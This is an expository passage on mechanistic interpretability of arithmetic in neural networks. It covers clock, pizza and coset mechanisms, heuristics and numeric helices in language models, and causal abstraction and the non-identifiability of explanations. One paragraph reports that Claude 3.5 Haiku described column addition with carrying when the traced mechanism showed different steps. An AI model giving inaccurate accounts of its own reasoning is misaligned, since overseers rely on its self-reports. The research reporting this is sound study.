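They examined the signals that reach the first layer of neurons, before the step that replaces negative values with zero. If attention had already combined the angles, as it does in the clock, the signals at each frequency should trace a circle, with one point for each sum. If the network had only added the two vectors, the signals should fill a disc. The team downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples and found a disc in both. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the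 variation in the signals. In both networks, the neurons also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern.

When a network received the two vectors side by side rather than added together, the signals formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, instead of a disc. The torus keeps the position of each input separate. Adding the two positions reduces it to the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the two shapes as one family.

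Their result is good evidence against one part of the clock explanation, the claim that the network has already multiplied the coordinates by the time the signals reach the neurons. It doesn't contradict most of the 2023 account of modulus 113. Nanda and colleagues found products of sines and cosines in the neurons' activations, which they measured after negative values had been replaced with zero. That replacement can itself create products from a sum, so a disc before it is compatible with products after it. The two downloaded networks also still differ in how much their final scores depend on the distance between the inputs. This difference may be one of degree, but a full account of the standard network has to explain it.

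### Shuffles, matrices and cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 shuffles of five cards form another. Doing one shuffle after another has the same effect as a single shuffle, but unlike in addition, the order matters. A network trained on this task receives two shuffles and has to name the combined one. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses this task and tests networks only on new combinations of familiar shuffles, so a network can succeed only by learning the rule. Two teams agreed that their networks had learned the rule, but described the procedure differently.

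Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the networks multiply matrices. A shuffle of five cards can be written as a grid of zeros and ones that shows where each card goes, and multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined shuffle. Such a translation of a group into matrices is called a representation. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the procedure for modulus 113 is a special case.

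To score a candidate answer, the network combines the product of the two shuffles with the reverse of the candidate and adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The total is highest when the candidate is right, because its reverse then puts every card back where it started. Two representations accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. One was a compressed version of the grid, and the other recorded whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. Removing the remaining 15 per cent did not change the loss.

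Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort shuffles into classes called cosets. For example, all the shuffles that move the card in place five to place one form a coset, and one neuron tests whether the combined shuffle belongs to it.

The card that starts in place five ends up in place one only if the second shuffle fills place one from the place where the first shuffle put the card. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places one to five, in order. It adds the value of the place from which the second shuffle fills place one, and subtracts the value of the place where the first shuffle put the card. Suppose the first shuffle puts the card in place two. If the second fills place one from place two, the total is 2 − 2 = 0, and the card ends up in place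 one. If the second fills place one from place one, the total is 4 − 2 = 2, so the neuron is active and the card must have ended up elsewhere. If the second fills place one from place four, the total is −2 − 2 = −4, and the neuron outputs zero even though the card has gone elsewhere, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. The 25 combinations of starting and final places together identify the combined shuffle.

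The final scores are consistent with both accounts. A network that uses cosets could give each candidate one point for every card that it puts in the same place as the combined shuffle. The right answer would get five points and any other at most three, since two different shuffles cannot differ in the position of just one card. The diagonal of the grid adds up to the same number, because it counts the cards that return to their starting places. The compressed version lowers every total by one, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The 85 per cent that seemed to support the matrices is therefore also what we would expect from cosets.

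The neurons are more informative. In the matrix account, a neuron could respond to any mixture of the entries in a grid, and most mixtures would take many different values across the 120 shuffles. Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron took only a few values before the zeroing step, one for each coset, and they report that causal experiments confirmed their account. This favours cosets as a description of the individual neurons. But the matrix account is wrong only if it is meant to explain how the neurons arrive at the entries, because each entry in the grid for the combined shuffle records whether a particular card ends up in a particular place, and a pair of coset neurons detects the same fact.

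Stander and colleagues nevertheless presented the accounts as conflicting. They wrote that understanding why two teams had interpreted the same kind of network so differently took extensive effort, and concluded that it is very hard to be confident about such work even on a small, well-understood task. In 2024, Wilson Wu and three colleagues published an attempt at a unified and verified account of networks that combine group elements. In 2025, researchers proposed a single account of clocks, pizzas and shuffles.

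### One template for all the variants

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) base their proposal on the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13, the factors of 91, determine the number modulo 91. If the remainder is 3 modulo 7, the number is 3, 10, 17 or another in that series. If it is 10 modulo 13, the number is 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each series is a coset, and the answer is 10, the only number below 91 in both.

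A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way. The team argues that the networks instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers close together on one of the circles. For example, in the table for 5 + 4 modulo 7, the positive scores belong to 1, 2 and 3 when k = 1, and to 2, 5 and 6 when k = 2. Only the answer, 2, is in both sets.

On this view, clocks and pizzas both follow the same template: choose several frequencies, for each one find an approximate coset that contains the answer, and take the overlap of these cosets. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that implement the same search procedure, one with a list and the other with a queue. The shuffling networks would follow the same template with exact cosets.

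This template is specific enough to make predictions. It implies that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the team found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks across a wide range of moduli. For the modulus 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that match exact cosets. In networks of one to four layers, the researchers could also replace the signals reaching first-layer neurons with simple waves without reducing accuracy. None of these results would fit a network that counted up in steps of one or stored each answer separately.

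The template has strong support for modular addition, but for shuffles its support depends on Stander and colleagues' findings. The team conjectures that it extends to all groups, but tested none of the groups between these two cases. The later paper on discs and tori does not provide independent support, because all five members of the team also worked on it. The team also could not explain why networks with one hidden layer and no learned vectors use every available frequency, while networks with an added layer or learned vectors use only a handful.

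### Rival mechanisms and rival descriptions

Two accounts describe rival mechanisms if some measurement or intervention would give different results depending on which is true. The clock and the pizza are rivals because they imply different scores for 6 + 3 modulo 7 and different signals at the first layer of neurons. Researchers still disagree about the standard transformer, but they can settle this by measuring more.

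The template and the pizza can both be true descriptions of the same network. A network can find overlapping approximate cosets by averaging points on circles, just as an old adding machine carries by turning toothed wheels. One description may still be more useful than the other for a given purpose. The template helps predict how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus, while the pizza helps predict which sums will go wrong when someone removes all but one circle.

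Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose as a general criterion that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They add that this criterion makes sense only relative to a chosen level of abstraction. Clock and pizza networks implement different procedures if multiplying coordinates counts as a step, but the same procedure if the steps are only to find approximate cosets and take their overlap.

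They tested a method based on this idea on networks whose procedures they already knew. They built transformers by hand that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures sort the list and two count duplicates, and they built 100 variants of each procedure. The method compares how easily the activations of one network can be converted into those of another. It distinguished the individual procedures, but it also gave the sorting networks an average similarity of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting networks. Whether two networks use the same procedure may therefore be partly a matter of degree, even for procedures written by hand.

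The way researchers describe a network can also hide the procedure it uses. Networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime, and earlier studies had found waves of every frequency in them, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that those studies had arranged the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 2 for 3², 6 for 3³ and 5 for 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can therefore add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 12. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the waves reduced to a few frequencies, and the network turned out to be adding exponents around a circle.

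## Language models that add by combining many partial rules

The networks that learned modular addition were trained only on that task, whereas sums are a tiny part of the text a language model learns to predict. Researchers have had much more trouble finding a procedure behind a language model's answers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the models they studied have no single procedure for arithmetic and instead combine many heuristics, partial rules that are right for some inputs and only raise or lower the odds of an answer for others.

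### Finding the neurons that matter

The researchers studied four open models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) and described Llama3-8B in the most detail. It treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it produces an answer such as 158 in one step instead of digit by digit. The researchers gave it short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and kept only those it answered correctly.

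The researchers used activation patching to find which attention heads and MLP layers matter, testing one at a time. They patched outputs from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", into "226 − 68 =" and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. A few attention heads matter because they copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer there. When the researchers kept this circuit and set everything else to its average activation, the model retained 96 per cent of its performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

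Patching single neurons narrowed the circuit further, to about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, which were enough to get the sums right. To find out what these neurons do, the team charted each one's activation for every pair of numbers and checked which answers its output weights make more likely. One neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the result leaves a certain remainder or fits a pattern of digits, when one of the inputs is even, or when both inputs are the same.

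A program then sorted the neurons into types. It compared the inputs that activate a neuron most with the inputs that a heuristic describes, and counted a match if the overlap exceeded 0.6. For each operation, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one heuristic. The labels alone are weak evidence, because the threshold is lenient and the researchers drew up the list of heuristics by looking at the neurons. They acknowledged that human preconceptions may have shaped the list.

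Removing neurons was a better test. The team switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type and tested the model on sums that the heuristic did and did not cover. Accuracy on the covered sums fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and generally fell less on the others. The team also switched off neurons whose heuristics applied to each particular sum. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

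Removing a type of heuristic makes many answers less secure but leaves most of them right, because other heuristics still favour the right number. Neither a lookup table nor a machine that carries digits would respond to damage in this way. The team also found the same dependence on heuristics in copies of Pythia saved throughout its training, and saw no sign of a switch between mechanisms like the one in the network that learned to add modulo 113.

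### Numbers on a helix

A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) claimed in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models of the same kind do have a procedure, a version of the clock. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right, respectively.

In these models, the vector for a number has a part that grows steadily with the number and parts that move around circles, repeating every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A circle combined with the steady rise makes a helix. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 36 and 46 have the same angle, so that angle records the last digit. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle.

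| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | What the total means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it is 95 |

As in the clock, the extra circles guard against noise. On the circle with period 100, 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees from 95, but on the circle with period 2 they are opposite it.

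Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching it into GPT-J in place of the model's own activations for a number. The helix raised the score of the right answer by about 86 per cent as much as the original activations did. They found that layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the answer and that later layers turn it into a token. However, they could not isolate the step that would make this procedure a clock, which combines the two helices into one. They suspected that the models use trigonometric identities, but added that the clock might be one of several methods working together. Their evidence for the clock was weaker in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

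Circular representations of numbers are not enough to fill this gap. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic patterns are universal in language models' number representations, but that models with similar patterns can differ fundamentally in how those representations are organised.

### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for the model in which 30 million artificial units, called features, replace the neurons. Features are easier to label than neurons because each tends to respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers traced which features contributed to an answer, then suppressed those features in the original model to check that the answer changed as expected.

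For 36 + 59, they found two paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that works out its last digit. In the first, features for adding a number near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn activates a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

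The digits 6 and 9 make 15, so column addition has to carry 1 into the tens, and losing that carry would give 85. Neither path contains a carry, but the model still gets 95 because its estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. This works as long as the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85, and the model would give the same wrong answer as a child who forgot to carry.

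When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The reply correctly explains why the answer is 95, but it doesn't match the steps they had traced. They traced the answer again using the question's wording from this exchange and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learns to do addition separately.

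Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of the mechanism, so their trace can't rule out a carry step somewhere in the model.

The researchers have better evidence that the last-digit path is a general mechanism. The feature for 6 plus 9 also becomes active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A single feature therefore helps to produce the last digit in very different settings, which is what Davies required of a causal common factor.

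### Looking for a carry

Other studies have looked for the carry directly. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. The probes detected carries in three-digit sums with nearly perfect accuracy by the model's nineteenth layer. But as *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out, detecting the carries doesn't show that the model uses them. The same paper questions whether the addition circuits found so far capture what models really do, since the carry is essential to the algorithm for adding.

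*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. The researchers intervened on the units group and changed the units digit of an answer, in cases where the change should have carried into the tens. They concluded that the groups work largely independently and that something else probably handles carries. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the estimate of size could handle them.

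Transformers can learn an explicit carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer, trained only on multiplication, that represents the carry when its training examples have a space before each digit of the answer. The paper attributes the lack of an explicit carry in large language models to training data that never required them to carry systematically.

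### Whether the parts make one mechanism

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) makes the contrast between heuristics and rotation less sharp. The paper examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six places round the circle of twelve on which it represents the months. When the researchers transferred the relevant activations from the month question into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114.

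Researchers traced most of the addition in one layer to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that layer. The neurons form clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each cluster, every active neuron contributes an arrow on a circle, and the arrows add up to one that points towards the answer. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The model uses subsets of the same neurons for problems about months, weekdays and hours.

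One of these neurons responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. Nikankin and colleagues would have classified it as a heuristic about remainders, which is correct but incomplete. The neuron is also part of a larger arrangement, where it makes the right answer stand out from its neighbours. When Feucht and colleagues switched off this neuron and its partner for even sums, probability moved from the right month to the months on either side. The neurons also supply part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. In this model, the partial rules are better organised than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests.

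The result covers only one model. The researchers also had to set the circular patterns to ten times their normal size before they could reliably steer the answer, which suggests that other parts of the model also influence the answer.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found related evidence in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models. They presented the same calculation in symbols, in Python code and as a word problem, and a small set of neurons mattered in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions. The activations came from the layers that produce the answer, so they may have carried the answer itself. The repair shows that the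 formats share a way of expressing the result, but it is weaker evidence that they share the steps leading to it.

All these Llama models date from 2024. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) covers three newer small models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT. It proposes that they treat the carry as a continuous quantity rather than an on-off switch, and that they round it imprecisely.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested larger models from 2025 on long additions and found that they all did badly as the numbers grew. In most errors, the model either misaligned the two numbers or got a borderline carry wrong, carrying when the digits made 9 or failing to carry when they made 10. These two kinds of error made up 87.9 per cent of the total for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 per cent for GPT-5 and 92.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

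Imprecise rounding would explain the borderline errors, because 9 and 10 are on either side of the threshold for carrying. Someone who forgets to carry should do so as often with 8 + 9 as with 5 + 5. But *AI-rithmetic* examined only the models' answers, so it can't confirm that GPT-5 or the others contain such a mechanism. Larger models and newer ones may add differently.

### When the partial rules conflict

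A defender of rule-based explanation can say that a collection of heuristics is a determinate process, because the weights fix exactly how the heuristics combine. A critic can reply that this process is not adding, because no part of it corresponds to addition. It is hard to choose between these views when the heuristics all support the right answer, so it helps to look at a case where the heuristics conflict.

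Suppose a simplified model has two heuristics for adding 36 and 59. One estimates the answer and gives each candidate 10 points minus its distance from the estimate. The other gives a bonus to every candidate ending in 5. The model outputs the candidate with the most points.

| Candidate | Estimate 92, bonus 6 | Estimate 89, bonus 6 | Estimate 89, bonus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 9 | **12** | 9 |
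| 89 | 7 | 10 | **10** |
| 92 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 95 | **13** | 10 | 7 |

With an estimate of 92, the model gives the right answer. With an estimate of 89, it answers 85 if the bonus is large and 89 if the bonus is small. The defender is right that there is a definite fact about what the model does in each case and why. But the last two columns have the same heuristics, "roughly this size" and "ends in 5", and different answers, so an explanation that lists the heuristics without their strengths can't determine the output.

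The critic is right that neither heuristic adds by itself, but together they correspond to addition as long as the estimate is good enough. The sum does end in 5 and is near 92, and no other number fits both descriptions as well. Similarly, neither gate in the one-bit adder adds by itself. The critic's point holds when the estimate is too far off. Nothing in arithmetic then determines whether the size or the last digit should take priority, because at least one of the heuristics leads away from the true sum.

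Experiments on real models have produced similar conflicts. The Anthropic researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 while Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding 36 and 59. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the approximate size and worked out the last digit from 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The weights determined both answers, but the two-path description predicts only the first.

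Ordinary mistakes also depend on how strongly the heuristics support the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that more heuristic neurons applied to the sums Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, although they had suspected that it fails when too few heuristics apply. On the sums it got wrong, these neurons together gave the right answer slightly less support. Someone who knew only which heuristics applied would therefore have expected the model to do better on the sums it got wrong.

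### Too long or too fragmented to explain

The complete calculation over all the weights accounts for these strengths and predicts every answer, including the mistakes, but it doesn't explain what 36 + 59 has in common with 46 + 49. It is rule-based in the sense that the software follows explicit rules for multiplying and adding. Those rules explain how the hardware gets from one activation to the next, but they are the same whether the network has learned to add, to translate French or to recite a memorised table of sums.

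The complete calculation is also longer than the list of answers it is supposed to explain. Llama3-8B has about eight billion weights, but there are only about 500,000 sums in which the two numbers and their total are all whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. The comparison is a little unfair because the same weights do much besides arithmetic. But a description of 3,200 neurons is much shorter than the table of sums, and a description of 28 neurons in six clusters is shorter still, although it covers only one layer and smaller numbers.

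A long description can still explain how something works. A full wiring diagram of an adder with a thousand columns would fill a book, but an engineer who understood one column would understand them all. Fragmentation is a more serious problem than length. A reader who learns one entry in a phrase book can't use it to work out the next. A long collection of heuristics can still explain a model's behaviour if each heuristic does the same job across many sums.

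An intervention can test whether a description of a network's parts explains its behaviour. A good description should predict which answers will change when someone alters a part, and roughly how, without rerunning the whole network. Feucht and colleagues' account of the neurons for odd and even sums meets this standard. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues identified meet it on average, because removing one type of heuristic does the most damage to the sums it covers. The two-path account of Claude 3.5 Haiku meets it for 98 and narrowly misses it for 91. None of these descriptions is complete, but each explains more than a table of answers does.

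These rules can also explain wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B fails on some longer questions about months, such as which month comes twenty months after October. October is the tenth month, so the intermediate sum should be 30. Feucht and colleagues took activations from month questions that the model had got wrong and transferred them into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly on the month question but failed to turn the sum into a month.

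## How many explanations fit the same network

An intervention can show that a description of a network's parts is wrong, but several descriptions may still correctly predict the result of every intervention tried so far. Statisticians call a model identifiable when the data allow only one setting of its parameters. Similarly, interpretability researchers call an explanation of a network identifiable when the evidence and the criteria in use allow only that explanation. Philosophers pointed out that several descriptions can fit the same physical object well before anyone raised the problem for networks.

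### Programs in stones and walls

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. His premise was that an object never returns to exactly the same state. A stone warming in the sun, for example, has a different temperature at 9:00, 9:01 and 9:02. If we label the first state "7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1", the second "4 + 3 + 1 = 8" and the third "85", the stone has added 47 and 38 by column addition. With other labels, it has taken the first steps of counting up from 47. John Searle similarly wrote in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same structure as the program.

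David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the mapping must also hold for states the system might have been in. A program for column addition would have gone through other steps if it had started with 41 + 38. The labels on the stone cover only the states it passed through, so they don't determine what would have happened in that case. Anyone can enter 41 and 38 into the row of eight adders and check that the voltages change as the program requires. Searle accepted that a definition of computation with causal conditions like this might exclude his wall, but he thought it did not answer his main objection, about the role of the observer.

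Chalmers found that this requirement was not enough. A stone with a clock and a dial attached would meet it for any automaton without inputs, since the clock moves the stone reliably from one state to the next and the dial supplies spare states for the runs that never happened. A program's state usually has several parts, such as the digits and the carry, so he also required each part to correspond to a separate part of the object. The object's parts must also affect one another as the program requires, which is extremely unlikely in a stone.

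Putnam also argued that if an object gives the right outputs for its inputs, it implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs, so nothing inside it is a reason to prefer one automaton over another. This second claim matters more for neural networks than his first, because it concerns rival procedures that give the same answers.

### Swapping one value inside a network

Interpretability researchers use a test that resembles Chalmers's requirement. They check whether an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network, meaning that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

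Researchers test a match with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching guided by a proposed algorithm. They run the network on a source input, take the activations that the alignment map assigns to one of the algorithm's variables, and patch them into the network's run on another input, the base. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the outputs agree.

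Suppose a network receives three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. It should output 1 if a and b are both 1, or if c is 1. One algorithm first computes "a and b", then checks whether that result or c is 1. Another computes "a or c" and "b or c", and outputs 1 if both results are 1. The two algorithms give the same answer for all eight possible inputs.

The network has one hidden unit, which adds a and b, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The value of c goes straight to the output, which is 1 if the hidden unit and c add up to at least 1. The hidden unit might stand for "a and b" in the first algorithm or "a or c" in the second. In each row of the table, the experimenter copies the unit's value from the source into the base.

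| Base (a, b, c) | Source (a, b, c) | Output if the unit is "a and b" | Output if the unit is "a or c" | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first algorithm predicts all four outputs and the second only two. Looking for "a or c" elsewhere in the network would not help the second algorithm, because the network does not retain that value after the first step. The inputs 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0 give different values for "a or c", but after the first step both leave the hidden unit and c at 0, so no alignment map can recover the difference.

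### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

This example was built so that one explanation would be clearly better than the others. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether the same is true of trained networks. It used networks small enough to list all the candidate explanations. The main network computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three units each.

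Researchers can look for an explanation in two ways. They can first find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when the rest is deleted, and then work out which logic gate each of its units computes. Or they can start with an algorithm and search the network for places where the algorithm passes the interchange test.

In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of about 536 consistent readings as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For the other method, they tried two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both, and the other checks for the first input without the second or the second without the first. Both algorithms passed every interchange test, and the team found 159 alignments in total.

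One unit can be read as several gates, depending on which activations count as "on". Suppose a unit's activation is the number of 1s in its input, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if anything above 0 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The rest of the circuit rules out some of these readings, but often not all. The team did not count readings that only swap 0 and 1, so the relabelling that turns an AND gate into an OR gate does not inflate the totals.

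As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

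These totals mix several kinds of disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But some of the 85 circuits may be alternative routes to the same output, like two staircases to a roof, since each shows only what a part of the network can do once the rest is removed. Having several routes would not mean there is no fact about how the network is organised.

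The OR and AND readings have a different source, since each leaves out a distinction that the counting unit makes. Calling the unit an OR gate ignores the difference between 1 and 2, and calling it an AND gate ignores the difference between 0 and 1. "It counts the 1s" keeps both differences and explains why each cruder reading fits. The two XOR algorithms are harder to reconcile this way because both passed every swap.

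### Maps that do the algorithm's work

Networks often spread a quantity over many units, as the network that added modulo 113 did with its circles. A variable might be stored in the sum of two activations, so that neither unit holds it alone. Most researchers therefore allow an alignment map to rotate the axes before it assigns activations to variables. These maps are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them to be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) works out what follows if non-linear maps are allowed.

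Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs the task. In every layer, each input must produce a different pattern of activations, and each possible output must have some pattern that leads to it. The network must also be large enough to give the algorithm's variables separate places in the right order, and the possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. The three-input network fails the first condition, but according to Sutter and colleagues, untrained transformers almost always meet it if we ignore rounding.

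Because every input has its own pattern, the map can work like a lookup table, matching each pattern to its input and therefore to the value any chosen variable should have for that input. After a swap, it can match the new combination of values to a pattern that happens to make the network give the output the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only produces the answer the map selected. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, which means matching the known cases so closely that the match may not extend to new ones. Their proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited amount of data.

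They therefore tried to train reversible neural networks to serve as the maps. In one task, a small network received two pairs of number lists and had to answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did, and no if only one did. Linear maps found the two intermediate results, whether each pair matched, in the early layers but did much worse in the third. Non-linear maps fit nearly perfectly in every layer, which removed the difference that might have suggested where the network stores these results. Even on a network with random weights, they scored over 80 per cent.

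The other main task used sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink, and models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm records the order of the names in a single inner variable and uses it to pick the next name. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, the most complex map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The fit of linear maps rose with the model's performance and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

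No map tested worked well for one algorithm, which copies the first list of numbers and then computes the answer in a single step. It scored around 50 per cent even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues think the maps were too small, since the network does seem to retain the list. Still, researchers can't yet produce a perfect alignment with every algorithm they choose.

Putnam's labels on the stone failed because they covered only one actual run. These alignments cover every input and every swap between inputs, so Chalmers's first requirement does not exclude them. They are much closer to Putnam's claim about systems with the right inputs and outputs, and similarly succeed because nearly all the structure is in the mapping. The network contributes more than the stone because it has to preserve its inputs and solve the task.

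Chalmers also requires each part of the program's state to correspond to a separate part of the object. This would exclude the non-linear maps, since they mix all the activations in a layer before dividing them up. But if "part" means a single unit or a set of units, it would also exclude rotations. The circles in the modular addition network would then not count, even though removing them destroyed the network's ability to add.

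### Reasons to restrict the maps

Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma in choosing how to map an explanation onto a network. Almost any explanation fits if researchers allow any map, but if they allow only linear maps, they may miss whatever the network stores in another form. The helices on which language models place numbers may be an example.

The way a network computes gives some support to using linear maps. Every unit begins by taking a weighted sum of activations, so the next layer can immediately use any quantity that a weighted sum can recover. If recovering a quantity takes an eight-layer network, the next layer can't use it without a similar amount of computation. This suggests that a map should be no more powerful than the layers that remain, which is a looser limit than linearity because several layers together can apply several non-linear steps.

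Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If the algorithm aligns with that network as well as with the trained one, the alignment isn't evidence of what training produced. In the task with names, this control favours linear maps. The control helps researchers judge evidence, but it doesn't define what it means to implement an algorithm.

Researchers had an earlier version of this debate about probes, because a sufficiently powerful probe can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Some proposed checking how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others proposed penalising it for its complexity. Sutter and colleagues report that none of these proposals settled the debate.

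Penalising complexity at least identifies the problem with unrestricted maps. An explanation of this kind consists of an algorithm and a map. If the map needs an entry for every input, the explanation is at least as long as a table of the answers, however short the algorithm is. But nobody has justified a rule for how much worse a fit to accept in return for a simpler map, so a range of intermediate cases remains open.

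### Different circuits for the same task

No one can enumerate every circuit in a language model, but several studies from 2026 also looked for multiple explanations on a larger scale. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence of tokens such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. The team drew the tokens from four ranges of frequency in the training text, from rare to common, and added a mixed sample. An automatic search then removed every connection that made little difference to the output. Three searches for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion weights, produced 75 circuits.

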